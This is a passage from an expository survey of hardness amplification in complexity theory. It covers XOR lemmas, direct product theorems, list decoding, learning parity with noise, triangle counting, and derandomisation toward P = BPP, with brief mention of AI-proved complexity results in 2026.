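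Each step adds a small error and multiplies the earlier errors by p, so the total error is at most 1/(1 − p) times the error of a single step. Radhakrishnan's final bound shows that circuits of size ε²(1 − p)²s have correlation at most pᵏ + ε with the XOR of k copies. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this circuit size is a millionth of s for any number of copies. The functions can also differ, as long as each is hard enough.

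### What the older proofs lose

Goldreich and colleagues compare Levin's proof with Impagliazzo's and with a third of their own. The third proof first shows that it is hard to get all k answers right, then uses a theorem of Goldreich and Levin to turn this into a statement about XOR. All three proofs give a bound with an error term ε, and with a smaller ε the bound holds only against smaller circuits. They differ in how fast the main term falls as the number of copies grows. The last column of the table gives the number of copies needed to bring the main term below 0.01 when δ = 0.05.

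| Proof | Main term of the correlation bound | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Levin | (1 − 2δ)ᵏ | 44 |
| Impagliazzo, hard core of density δ | about 2(1 − δ)ᵏ | 104 |
| Goldreich and colleagues | (1 − δ)^(k/3), times a factor that grows with n | more than 270 |
| Hard core of density 2δ | (1 − 2δ)ᵏ | 44 |

Levin's proof gave the strongest bound of the three when Goldreich and colleagues first wrote their survey. Holenstein's denser hard core has since allowed Impagliazzo's approach to match the main term of Levin's bound.

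The entropy argument of Shimizu and Yasunaga also covers sums modulo larger primes, but its size loss grows with the number of copies, k. For XOR, the loss is a factor of about 2k² ln(k/ε)/ε², ignoring constants. With 50 copies and ε = 0.01, this is about 400 million, compared with 120,000 for the proof from the hard-core lemma.

### Voting with three random partners

*Simple XOR lemma* (Viola, 2026) gives a two-page proof that replaces Levin's estimate with a majority vote. Suppose again that C predicts f(x)f(y) with correlation c. The new predictor for f(x) draws three random inputs y1, y2 and y3, and takes the majority of C(x, y1)f(y1), C(x, y2)f(y2) and C(x, y3)f(y3). Each product is a guess at f(x), because if C is right, multiplying its answer by f(yi) leaves f(x).

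For values of +1 and −1, the majority of z1, z2 and z3 is (z1 + z2 + z3 − z1z2z3)/2. With x fixed, the three guesses are independent and each averages t(x), so their majority averages (3t(x) − t(x)³)/2. Multiplying by f(x) and averaging over all x gives the majority's correlation with f. The first term contributes 3c/2, and the second subtracts at most p³/2 because t(x) lies between −p and p. Some choice of y1, y2 and y3 does at least as well as the average, and we can hardwire those inputs and their answers into the circuit.

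The vote uses 3 copies of C and 5 more gates. If this is within size s, its correlation with f is at most p, so (3c − p³)/2 ≤ p. Therefore

c ≤ (2p + p³)/3.

With p = 0.9, the correlation for two copies is at most 0.843, a little above the ideal 0.81, for circuits about a third the size of those in the hypothesis. Levin's proof gives the same bound only for circuits about 900 times smaller than those in the hypothesis, ignoring constants.

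The vote of three is less useful once the correlation is small, because each doubling of the number of copies then reduces it by only about a third. A correlation of 0.01 falls to 0.0067, whereas squaring would give 0.0001. Viola gets a faster decrease by using more votes, about 1/√c. This reduces the correlation for two copies to p raised to a power greater than 1, but Viola notes that a majority vote can't achieve the full square.

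### A random threshold

Viola's *Revisiting the XOR lemma* (2026) comes within a constant factor of the square by replacing the majority with a random threshold. The circuit averages C(x, yi)f(yi) over many random inputs yi. It then picks R uniformly between −2p and 2p, and answers +1 if the average is above R and −1 otherwise. If the average is a, and a is within this range, the answer's expected value over R is a/(2p). For example, if p = 0.1 and a = 0.05, then R is below a with probability 0.25/0.4 = 62.5%, so the answer's expected value is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, five times a.

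Since t(x) is between −p and p, the sample average falls outside the range from −2p to 2p only if it differs from t(x) by more than p. With about ln(1/p)/p² samples, this is so rare that the expected value of the new circuit's answer is within p/4 of t(x)/(2p). If C had a correlation of at least 3p² with the XOR, the new circuit's correlation with f would be at least 3p/2 − p/4 = 1.25p, which exceeds the upper bound of p. So if p is at most 1/2, circuits of size about p²s/ln(1/p) have a correlation below 3p² with the XOR of two copies.

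| Correlation limit for f | Bound for two copies | Size loss, Viola | Size loss, earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 230 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 46,000 | 100 million |

The size losses in the table ignore constants, and those for earlier proofs are 1/p⁴, the least that Viola finds in any of them.

Levin's circuit is very similar and also makes close decisions at random, but its threshold in effect lies between −p and p. When t(x) is close to p, the average over the sample often falls outside this range, and the circuit has to cut it off at the end of the range. This biases its answers, and reducing the bias enough to bound a correlation of about p² takes around 1/p⁴ samples. Viola's wider range makes cut-offs very rare with far fewer samples, but it also halves the slope from t(x)/p to t(x)/(2p). This is partly why the bound is 3p² instead of close to p².

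A bound of 3p² improves on p only if p is below 1/3, so it does not help at first with a mildly hard function. For δ = 0.05, one can start with the vote of three and switch to the random threshold when the threshold gives a better bound. Repeated doubling then takes 1,024 copies to reduce the correlation from 0.9 to below 0.01, while the main term in Levin's bound falls below 0.01 after 44 copies. The saving in circuit size is therefore most useful for functions that are already fairly hard.

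## Demanding every answer, and the problem of uniform algorithms

The XOR of k answers is a single bit, which a solver can guess correctly half the time. Reporting all k answers is harder. The direct product of f takes k independent random inputs x1, …, xk and returns the whole list f(x1), …, f(xk), and a solver succeeds only if every entry is right. If f is δ-hard, a circuit that handles the inputs separately succeeds with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.60 for k = 10 and 0.077 for k = 50.

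The direct product theorem extends this bound to circuits that read all the inputs together. If f is δ-hard for size s, then no circuit of size s′ gets all k answers right with probability above (1 − δ)ᵏ + ε, where s′ is smaller than s by a factor polynomial in k, 1/δ and 1/ε.

The hard-core lemma gives a short proof. Let H be a hard-core set of density 2δ. Small circuits cannot distinguish f's values on H from coin flips. If m of the k inputs land in H, a small circuit therefore gets all the answers right with probability at most about 2⁻ᵐ. Each input contributes a factor of 1 if it misses H and 1/2 if it lands there, which averages to (1 − 2δ) + δ = 1 − δ. The inputs are independent, so the product of the k factors averages to (1 − δ)ᵏ.

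The error term ε partly reflects a real limit on hardness amplification. In *Direct Product Hardness Amplification*, Lanzenberger and Maurer (2021) cite a result that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, gives problems whose direct product an attacker can solve with some tiny probability, however many copies there are. In *Nondeterministic Direct Product Reductions and the Success Probability of SAT Solvers*, Drucker (2013) shows that circuits only polynomially smaller than those in the hypothesis have extremely small success probabilities, but he assumes that f is hard even for nondeterministic circuits, which can use a lucky guess.

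### Planting the real input

The standard proof does not use a hard core. It turns a circuit C for the direct product into a circuit for f. Given x, the new circuit draws k − 1 other inputs at random, puts x in a random position among them and runs C on the whole list. It has the correct answers for the other inputs hardwired, so it can check C's answers on them.

Suppose C gets all 50 answers right on 10% of lists and flips coins on the rest. The new circuit uses C's answer for x only when C is right on all 49 other inputs, and otherwise draws a new list. Coin flips pass this test one time in 2⁴⁹, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right. If the circuit always used C's answer, it would be right only about 55% of the time.

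This fails only for inputs that rarely or never appear in a list that C solves. Suppose a fraction β of inputs never appear in one. Then every list that C solves contains none of these inputs, and a random list contains none of them with probability (1 − β)⁵⁰. Since C solves 10% of lists, (1 − β)⁵⁰ is at least 0.1, so β is at most 4.5%. The new circuit therefore errs on fewer than 5% of inputs, which is impossible if f is 0.05-hard. This agrees with the theorem, because 10% is above the formula's limit of 7.7%.

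A real solver may get 45 of the 50 answers right on one list and 30 on another. In a 1997 proof, Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson therefore had the new circuit accept C's answer for x with a probability that falls as C makes more mistakes on the other inputs. If C succeeds more often than (1 − δ)ᵏ, its mistakes must tend to occur together, so making few mistakes on the other inputs is evidence that its answer for x is right.

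### From all the answers to their XOR

In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Levin proved a theorem that connects the direct product to XOR. It concerns a predictor that is given a random subset of the positions in a hidden k-bit string and predicts the XOR of the bits in those positions with advantage γ. The theorem gives an efficient algorithm that queries the predictor and produces a short list of strings that includes the hidden one.

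The list can be short because at most 1/(4γ²) strings fit the predictor this well, which is 25 when γ = 0.1. The squares of the predictor's correlations with the 2ᵏ possible strings add up to 1. Each string that fits has a correlation of at least 2γ, so it contributes at least 4γ² to this sum.

To find one bit of the string, we can ask the predictor for the XOR of the bits in a random subset of positions, then add or remove that bit's position and ask again. If both predictions are right, their XOR is the bit. When the predictor is right more than three quarters of the time, both predictions are right more than half the time, so a majority vote over many subsets finds the bit. When the predictor is right less often, the algorithm guesses the correct XORs for a few random subsets. It combines these guesses to get the XORs for many more subsets, so each comparison needs only one prediction.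 Each set of guesses gives one candidate string.

In hardness amplification, the hidden string is the list of answers f(x1), …, f(xk). A circuit that predicts the XOR of a random subset of these answers with advantage γ can therefore be turned into one that finds all of them with probability of order γ². So if finding all the answers with that probability is impossible, predicting the XOR with advantage γ is impossible too.

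Yao's lemma concerns the XOR of a fixed number of answers, not the XOR of a random subset. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* connects the two by drawing 2k inputs. A random subset of them has exactly k members with probability of order 1/√k, which is 8% for k = 50. When the subset has k members, a circuit for the XOR of k copies predicts the XOR of their answers. Otherwise, the prediction is a coin flip. An advantage of 0.01 on the XOR of 50 copies therefore becomes an advantage of 0.0008 on random subsets of 100 inputs.

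This route needs more copies than the proof from the hard core and, as Shimizu and Yasunaga point out, it fails for sums modulo a prime p above 2. For such p, the Goldreich–Levin theorem concerns sums in which each answer is multiplied by a random coefficient between 0 and p − 1. These are ordinary sums only when every coefficient is 0 or 1. With 50 answers, the chance that 25 coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0 is about one in nine for p = 2, but about one in 5.7 billion for p = 3. Shimizu and Yasunaga's entropy argument does not need this step.

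### Allowing some mistakes

Requiring every answer to be right is a poor test when honest users also make mistakes. In a CAPTCHA, a website shows distorted text to tell people from programs. Suppose a person reads 90% of the puzzles correctly and a program reads 50%. If the website sets 50 puzzles and requires 50 right answers, the program almost never passes, but the person passes only 0.5% of the time. If it requires 35 right answers, the person almost always passes, and a program that solves each puzzle independently passes 0.33% of the time.

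A program may also look at all 50 puzzles before answering any of them. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2007), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, gave the first proof that thresholds still work in this case. Suppose every solver with a certain running time fails on a single puzzle with probability at least δ. An attacker who faces k puzzles should then make about δk mistakes. They prove that no somewhat faster solver can keep its mistakes to (1 − λ)δk with probability above

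2 exp(−λ²δ²k/64).

The bound is weak for small numbers of puzzles. In the example, δ is 0.5 and the website allows 15 mistakes instead of the expected 25, so λ is 0.4. With 50 puzzles, the formula gives more than 1, so it doesn't limit the attacker's chance of passing. For the formula to guarantee that an attacker passes at most 1% of the time, the website would need about 8,500 puzzles.

The proof again plants the real puzzle among random ones. If the solver makes at most (1 − λ)δk mistakes on the random puzzles, the reduction accepts its answer to the real one. Each further mistake multiplies the probability of acceptance by 1 − λδ/16, which is 0.9875 in the example.

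A sharp cutoff would not work. Suppose the limit is 15 mistakes on the other puzzles, and the solver nearly always makes exactly 16 mistakes in total. The cutoff would reject a right answer to the real puzzle, because all 16 mistakes are on the others, and accept a wrong one, because only 15 are. The reduction would accept mostly wrong answers. With the gradual rule, one extra mistake hardly changes the probability of acceptance.

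Here the reduction generates the other puzzles itself, and whoever generates a puzzle can check a response to it, even if the solver cannot. The reduction therefore needs no answers in advance. The same proof covers secret messages that an eavesdropper tries to guess, because the reduction can play both honest parties. Parallel repetition can fail when nobody can check the responses or when the protocol has more than three rounds.

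### Answers that a single program does not have

For most functions f, there is no fast way to generate random inputs together with their answers. A circuit can have the answers hardwired, but a uniform algorithm, which is one program for all input lengths, would have to compute them. That would require already having a fast algorithm for f, which is what we are trying to construct.

More computing time would not help, because the solver may not uniquely determine f. Suppose the lists of k inputs are divided into ten equal groups, and on each group the solver gives the answers of a different one of ten unrelated functions. It then solves the direct product of each function on at least 10% of lists. An algorithm given only this solver cannot determine which of the ten functions the user wants, so the best it can do is return ten candidates.

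Coding theorists have long dealt with the same problem. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some damage. If the damage is too great, several messages may be consistent with what arrived, and a list decoder returns all of them. Trevisan pointed out that direct product theorems are list decoding. The table of f's values is the message, the table of its direct product is the encoding, and a solver that is right on 10% of lists of inputs is a copy of the encoding with up to 90% of the entries damaged.

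The length of the list measures how far a proof is from being uniform. Choosing one of 1,000 candidates takes 10 bits of advice, or extra information given to the program. The planting proof needs much more advice. In the example with 50 inputs, ten draws already use 490 known answers, so a program that tried every combination of them would produce 2⁴⁹⁰ candidates.

Trevisan obtained uniform results for NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that are easy to check. In 2003 he showed that if every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm with accuracy slightly above 3/4, then every problem in NP has one with accuracy 1 − 1/(log n)ᶜ, for a certain constant c. In 2005 he lowered the starting accuracy to 1/2 + 1/(log n)ᶜ and raised the final accuracy to 1 − 1/p(n), for any polynomial p. His approach uses a number of advice bits polynomial in 1/γ, where γ is the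 advantage. When γ is as large as 1/(log n)ᶜ, there are few enough possible advice strings that a program can try them all.

### A decoder with a short list

Smaller advantages require a decoder whose list grows only polynomially as the solver's success rate falls. The first such decoder appeared in 2006, in *Approximate list-decoding of direct product codes and uniform hardness amplification*. The decoder gets the missing answers from the solver itself. It starts from one list of k inputs that the solver may have answered correctly, uses those answers to check others, and gradually builds a larger set of labelled inputs. With this decoder, the paper turned a problem that efficient algorithms get wrong on an inverse-polynomial fraction of inputs into one on which their advantage is smaller than 1 over any polynomial. A polynomial-time program can solve each problem with one round of simultaneous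 queries to an NP solver.

The gradual growth complicated the proof. To check one list against another, the decoder needs them to share many inputs, but independent random lists rarely do unless their inputs come from a small pool. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues (2008), in *Uniform Direct-Product Theorems*, avoid this problem by choosing the overlap deliberately. To build one candidate, their decoder draws a random list of k inputs, runs the solver on it, and keeps a random half of the inputs, A, along with the solver's answers for that half. To find f(x), the candidate proceeds as follows.

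- Draw a random list of k inputs that contains both A and x, and run the solver on it.
- If the solver's answers on A differ from the stored ones, discard the list and draw another.
- Otherwise, output the solver's answer for x.

The decoder never verifies the stored answers. But if the solver is right on 10% of lists, about one starting list in ten gives correct answers for A, which then work as a test. Suppose the solver gives ten wrong answers on a list of 50 inputs. The list passes only if the half A contains none of those ten inputs, which has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Most lists that pass therefore have few mistakes, and the answer for x is likely to be right.

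Let α be the solver's success rate on whole lists. For large enough k, Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that each starting list gives a good candidate with probability at least α/4. For α = 10%, 55 starting lists yield at least one good candidate with probability 3/4, and choosing among the 55 candidates takes 6 bits of advice. In general, the number of candidates is of order 1/α, and the best one errs on a fraction of inputs of order ln(1/α)/k.

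Both quantities are the best possible up to constant factors. The ten unrelated functions show that the list can't be much shorter than 1/α. The error can't be much smaller either, because a solver that computes f correctly on all but 4.5% of inputs still solves 10% of lists of 50, yet contains no information about f on the remaining inputs.

The constants are large. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* generalises the result to any distribution of inputs and gives explicit constants. To guarantee an error of at most 5% from a solver with a 10% success rate, its proof needs k above 30,000, while the theorem for circuits needs fewer than 50 copies.

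Combining the decoder with the Goldreich–Levin theorem also gives a uniform XOR lemma. Given a predictor with advantage γ on the XOR of k copies, the combined algorithm produces a list of on the order of 1/γ² candidates, the best of which again has error of order ln(1/γ)/k.

### Choosing from the list

A few correct answers are enough to choose a candidate, and a learner already receives them as labelled examples. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* uses this to build a booster that does not reweight examples. The booster groups the examples into sets of k, labels each set with the XOR of its members' labels, and runs the weak learner on the labelled sets. It then decodes the weak predictor into a list of candidates for the original function and tests each on fresh examples.

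The number of test examples grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and at least one has an error below 5%. The proof uses about 14,000 examples to choose a candidate whose error is, with high probability, below 20%.

To learn under the uniform distribution, this booster needs a weak learner for that distribution only, and it calls the learner once. The class must also contain the XOR of k copies of each of its functions. The class of monotone functions does not meet this requirement, because the XOR of monotone functions is usually not monotone, so a weak learner for the class need not have any advantage on the XOR. The booster is therefore consistent with Kearns and Valiant's example, in which monotone functions are weakly but not strongly learnable under the uniform distribution.

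### When a solver can check its answers

If a fast algorithm can check a proposed value of f(x), the reduction no longer needs the other answers. It places x among random inputs, runs the solver, checks the answer for x and tries again if the answer is wrong. Every step is uniform, and the output is a single algorithm instead of a list.

Lanzenberger and Maurer calculate how many attempts it takes to solve a single instance using a solver for two. A solver that treats the two instances separately and solves each 10% of the time solves both 1% of the time. Any solver that solves both 1% of the time should therefore be convertible into one that solves a single instance nearly 10% of the time. Under the older analysis, reaching 9.9% required about 76,600 attempts. Lanzenberger and Maurer show that the same procedure needs only 90, close to the 44 needed if the solver treats the instances separately.

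Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu developed a general version in 2023, which Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026) restate with explicit constants in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*. Suppose a solver gets all k answers right with probability α, where k is at least (32/δ) ln(4/α). Then for all but a fraction δ of inputs x, planting x gives the right answer with probability at least α/2. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k must be at least 2,361. On those inputs, at least one of 93 attempts gives the right answer with probability 99%.

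To see why, suppose that planting succeeded with probability below α/2 on a set of bad inputs with density 0.05. A random list of 2,361 inputs contains about 118 bad ones, and hardly any list contains far fewer, so whenever the solver gets a whole list right, it gets about 118 bad inputs right. Its 10% success rate cannot come from lists that avoid the bad inputs, so planting must succeed on bad inputs about 10% of the time on average.

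Matrix multiplication is a natural problem of this kind. We can check whether AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which takes far fewer steps than computing the product. If we stack the matrices A1, …, Ak on top of each other and place B1, …, Bk side by side, the product of the two large matrices includes every AiBi, so a solver for large random matrices also solves a direct product of smaller instances. When the amplified problem is a larger version of the original one, the result is called hardness self-amplification.

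For matrix multiplication, an algorithm that is correct on almost all inputs can be turned into a randomized algorithm that is probably correct on any given input. The new algorithm chooses random matrices R and S and writes A as (A − R) + R and B as (B − S) + S. AB is then the sum of four products, each of two uniformly random matrices. If the original algorithm is correct on 95% of random pairs, it computes all four products correctly with probability at least 80%, whatever A and B are.

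### Learning parity with noise

Aggarwal and colleagues apply the framework to learning parity with noise, a problem that several cryptographic systems rely on. The solver has to find a secret string of n bits from m equations. Each equation gives the XOR of a random subset of the secret's bits, but the stated value is wrong with probability η. Without the errors, the solver could find the secret by Gaussian elimination.

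A proposed secret is easy to check by counting the equations it violates. The true secret violates about a fraction η of them and a wrong one about half, so the check accepts any secret that violates at most a fraction 2η. With enough equations and η below 1/8, almost every instance has exactly one string that passes.

The new step merges k small instances into one large instance of the same problem. Each equation in the large instance is the XOR of one equation from each small instance, so it involves the kn bits of all the secrets. Its value is wrong when an odd number of the original values are wrong, so by the piling-up lemma the new error rate is (1 − (1 − 2η)ᵏ)/2. A solver that finds the large secret has found all k small ones.

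If an efficient algorithm solves the large problem on 10% of instances, another solves the small problem on 95% of instances. Equivalently, if every efficient algorithm fails on more than 5% of small instances, none solves even 10% of the large ones. The result is not known to extend to solving the small problem on every instance, because there is no known way to split an instance into random ones, as there is for matrices.

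The small instances have much less noise than the large one. For these success rates, the theorem requires k to be above about 16,800. If the large instance has an error rate of 25%, the small ones have a rate of about 0.002%. At that rate, more than a third of random sets of 50,000 equations contain no errors, so a solver can find a secret of up to about 50,000 bits by elimination in a few attempts. The theorem is therefore useful only for much longer secrets. As n grows with the success rates fixed, k and η stay constant, and this attack stops working.

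The same argument works for a sparse version in which each equation involves only a few of the secret's bits. Aggarwal and colleagues first include each bit in an equation independently with a small probability, which makes merging possible, and then keep only the equations with exactly the required number of bits.

### Natural problems without a check

Yes-or-no problems and counting problems often lack a fast way to check an answer. Results for them exist, but only for circuits. *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2022) studies the problem of deciding whether a random graph has an odd or even number of triangles. The graph has three groups of n vertices, and each possible edge between different groups is present with probability 1/2. Every triangle therefore has one vertex in each group.

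The proof splits each group of vertices into *a* parts. Choosing one part from each group gives *a*³ smaller graphs, and the XOR of their answers is the answer for the whole graph. Yao's lemma does not apply directly, because the smaller graphs can share edges and so are not independent. But any two of them share edges between at most one pair of parts. If all the other edges are fixed, each shared edge adds a fixed number of triangles, so the answer for either graph is an XOR over the shared edges, which a small circuit can compute. The proof uses this fact in place of independence. It also needs a stronger hard core, on which *f* stays hard even for circuits that can query whether other inputs belong to the hard core, as long as *f* is easy to compute on those inputs.

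A circuit with any constant advantage on random graphs therefore gives one that is right on nearly all of them. The new circuit is larger by only a constant factor, plus a term of order n². An earlier reduction by Goldreich then turns it into a randomised circuit that is right on every such graph with probability at least 2/3. On its own, Goldreich's reduction works only for circuits with an error rate of at most about 1 in 500.

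Shimizu and Yasunaga do the same for the exact number of triangles in an ordinary random graph, using their lemma about sums modulo a prime. They place k small random graphs inside a large one. The large graph's triangle count, minus the triangles that cross between the small graphs, is the sum of the small graphs' counts. A circuit that is right on 1% of large graphs therefore predicts this sum modulo a prime p with probability at least 1%. If p is at least 200, this is at least twice as good as guessing, and the lemma gives a circuit that finds the count for one small graph modulo p almost every time. Repeating this for several primes gives the exact count by the Chinese remainder theorem, and a known reduction extends the result to every graph.

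Previous reductions for exact counts needed a solver that was right on almost all random graphs, or at least on all but a small constant fraction. The new reduction works for any constant success rate α, and the circuit grows by a factor of about ln(1/α)/α², up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1%, that is about 46,000. The success rate can't be arbitrarily low, because a circuit that always outputs the expected number of triangles, rounded to an integer, is right on about a 1/n² fraction of graphs without counting anything.

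Neither triangle result is uniform. Shimizu and Yasunaga replace the true answers with random answers one copy at a time, and at each step their circuit must have the true answers for some of the other copies built in. No one knows whether a single program can carry out either reduction.

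## Amplifying with fewer random bits

The XOR of k copies of f takks k independent n-bit inputs, or kn bits in total. Functions on longer inputs can be much harder, so hardness has to be judged against input length. For n = 40 and k = 50, the XOR has a 2,000-bit input, but the XOR lemma shows that it is hard only for circuits smaller than those f is hard for, and those have at most about 27 billion gates. Most functions on 2,000 bits are hard for circuits with 10⁵⁹⁸ gates.

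The same problem remains when f is as hard as possible, meaning hard for circuits of size exponential in n. Reducing the advantage until it is exponentially small in n takes a number of copies proportional to n. The new input length m is proportional to n², so the advantage is exponentially small only in √m.

In 1997, Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed in *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits* that the inputs need not be independent. Their new function takes a random seed of length proportional to n and stretches it into k inputs, using a walk on a graph and a family of overlapping subsets. It then outputs the XOR of f on those inputs.

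### A walk that finds the hard core

In an expander graph, every vertex has the same small number of neighbours, but the graph is so well connected that the position of a random walk soon depends very little on where it started. To choose k inputs of n bits each, we use an expander with one vertex for each n-bit string, start at a random vertex and repeatedly move to a random neighbour. The k vertices on the walk are the k inputs. If each vertex has 16 neighbours, choosing the start takes n random bits and each step takes 4. When n = 40, choosing 50 inputs this way takes 236 random bits, instead of the 2,000 needed to choose them independently.

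The XOR lemma relies on the inputs rarely all missing the hard core H. If H has density d, independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. For a walk, the probability is at most

(1 − d)(1 − d(1 − λ))^(k−1),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a single step is from a jump to a fresh random vertex. For 16 neighbours, λ can be about 0.5. With d = 0.1, each step then multiplies the bound by 0.95, where an independent input would multiply it by 0.9. The bound for 50 vertices is 7.3%, compared with 0.5% for 50 independent inputs. A walk through 102 vertices brings it down to 0.5% and takes 444 bits.

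The saving grows with n. Suppose n is 1,000, H has density 2/3, and the probability of missing H must be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Independent sampling then needs 631 inputs, or 631,000 random bits, while a walk needs 1,708 vertices but only 7,828 bits.

The walk alone does not make the XOR hard, because fixing the other inputs leaves too little randomness in the remaining one. If a walk's first and third vertices are fixed, the second must be a neighbour of both. That leaves at most 16 possibilities, and a circuit can store f's values on all of them, however hard f is.

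### Subsets that barely overlap

A combinatorial design is a family of sets of the same size, any two of which share few elements. Here the elements are positions in the seed, and each input consists of the seed bits at the positions in one set.

For example, 25 seed bits can fill a grid with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. Each choice of a and b between 0 and 4 defines a line, which contains the bit in row ac + b (mod 5) of every column c. This gives 25 sets of five positions, and any two sets share at most one position because two different lines cross at most once. The 25 seed bits therefore produce 25 five-bit inputs, whereas independent inputs would take 125 bits. Curves of higher degree give more sets with slightly larger overlaps. On a 41 × 41 grid, parabolas and lines together produce 68,921 inputs of 41 bits from a seed of 1,681 bits, and any two inputs share at most two seed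 bits.

Healy, Vadhan and Viola (2005), in *Using Nondeterminism to Amplify Hardness*, explain what the small overlaps achieve. Let g equal f outside the hard core and return a random bit inside it. Small circuits can barely distinguish f(x) from g(x) for a single random x. Suppose a small circuit, given the seed, could distinguish the list f(x1), …, f(xk) from g(x1), …, g(xk).

- Replace f's answers with g's one at a time. The circuit must notice at least one of these changes, say the one at xi.
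- Fix all the seed bits that are not part of xi, choosing the values on which the circuit does best. Then xi is still uniformly random.
- Every other input now depends on only the few bits that it shares with xi, at most log₂ k of them in the designs that Healy and colleagues use. Its answer therefore fits in a table with at most k entries.
- The circuit together with these tables distinguishes f(xi) from g(xi). The tables add fewer than k² gates, so this contradicts the choice of H.

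In the 5 × 5 example, the tables are hardly needed, because each of the other answers is a constant, a single bit of xi, or the opposite of that bit.

Grids of this kind use about n² seed bits, which is no better than choosing n independent inputs. Impagliazzo and Wigderson need a seed of length proportional to n, so they let the sets overlap in a small constant fraction of their positions. The tables are then exponentially large, but the argument still works if the function is hard for exponentially large circuits.

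A design does not guarantee that the inputs reach the hard core. Suppose the hard core H is the set of inputs whose first bit is 1, which has density 1/2. In the 5 × 5 example, the first bits of all 25 inputs come from the five seed bits in column 0. Those five bits are all 0 for one seed in 32, and then every input misses H. If the 25 inputs were independent, they would all miss H with probability about 1 in 34 million.

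### Adding the two together

Impagliazzo and Wigderson combine the two devices by taking the bitwise XOR of the i-th design input and the i-th vertex of a walk. The design and the walk use separate parts of the seed. If we fix the walk, each input is a design input with certain bits flipped. The overlaps are unchanged, so small circuits still cannot distinguish f's answers from g's. If we fix the design's part of the seed, each input is a vertex of the walk with certain bits flipped, and it is in H when the vertex is in a shifted copy of H. All these copies have the same density, and the bound for the walk holds even if the target set changes at every step.

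Healy and colleagues use this to give a short proof. They replace f's answers with g's, a change that small circuits cannot detect. If any of the inputs lands in H, the XOR now includes a coin flip, and no circuit of any size can predict it. The probability that all the inputs miss H is exponentially small in n. If the original function is 1/3-hard for exponentially large circuits, the new function's input is only a constant factor longer, and circuits of size exponential in that length have an exponentially small advantage.

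### Removing randomness from algorithms

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may flip coins and must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. E is the class that a deterministic algorithm can solve in time 2^(cn) on inputs of length n, for some constant c. The main consequence of the 1997 paper, as stated in *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma* (Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2000), is that P = BPP if some problem in E requires circuits of size exponential in n for all but finitely many n.

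The theorem starts from a function f that is hard in the worst case. Encoding f as a polynomial in many variables makes it mildly hard on average, and derandomised XOR lemmas then reduce the advantage of small circuits to almost nothing. Noam Nisan and Wigderson had already shown how to use such a function to replace coin flips. Their generator applies a design to a short seed and outputs the function's value on each of the resulting inputs. An algorithm that behaved differently on these bits than on real coin flips would give a circuit that predicts the function. So a deterministic program can run the algorithm once for every seed and take a majority vote.

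This is why the input length matters so much. To replace a million coin flips, the function must be hard for circuits with somewhat more than a million gates, which is about 2²⁰. If its hardness is exponential in its input length, a seed of about 20 bits is enough, ignoring constants, so there are about a million seeds to try. If its hardness is exponential only in the square root of the length, the seed needs about 400 bits, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ seeds. In this second case, the number of seeds grows faster than any polynomial in the number of coin flips. For this reason, *Derandomization from Worst-Case Assumptions* (2006), a set of lecture notes, gets only a quasi-polynomial simulation of BPP from the XOR lemma with independent inputs. Membership in E is enough because the program already takes time exponential in the seed length to try every seed, so it can also take exponential time to compute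 the function.

Neither P = BPP nor the circuit bound for E appears to have been settled by early December 2026, although AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory that autumn. In October, OpenAI proved L = BPL, which means that coin flips add no power to algorithms with very little memory. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls this one of the great derandomisation conjectures "short of P=BPP".

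OpenAI also refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm does not cover NP problems in general. E also contains problems that provably take exponential time, and the open question is whether circuits designed separately for each input length can be much smaller.

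Nobody has refuted either statement. Both would follow from P = NP, so refuting either one would prove P ≠ NP, and Fortnow still described that question as open on December 3 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound for circuits that only add and multiply, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes.

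### Staying inside NP

An amplified problem is more useful if it stays in NP, so that the answer 1 still has a short proof. But proving that f(x1) ⊕ f(x2) is 1 requires showing that one of the two values is 1 and the other is 0. No one knows whether 0 answers to NP problems always have short proofs too, that is, whether NP is closed under complement. So the XOR of copies of an NP problem may fall outside NP.

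Ryan O'Donnell avoided this in 2004 by using only monotone combiners, whose output never falls when an input rises. One example is the majority of three values, which can be proved to be 1 by proving that two of the values are 1.

O'Donnell then asked which monotone combiners make the problem harder. Suppose a solver is given f's value on every input outside the hard core, and the values on the hard core are coin flips. The solver does well if the known values nearly determine the combiner's output, so the output must be sensitive to the unknown ones. He measured this sensitivity by choosing the combiner's k input bits at random and flipping each with probability δ. The combiner's noise stability is the probability that its output stays the same minus the probability that it changes. Replacing a bit with a coin flip changes it half the time, so flipping bits with probability δ corresponds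 to a hard core of density 2δ. The solver's correlation with the output is at most the square root of the noise stability.

The noise stability of XOR is (1 − 2δ)ᵏ, or 0.005 for δ = 0.05 and k = 50. A majority vote over many copies is much worse for amplification, since its noise stability stays near 0.71 for this δ however large k is. A solver that answers with the majority of the known values is right about 90% of the time, because the vote is rarely close enough for the unknown 10% to change the result.

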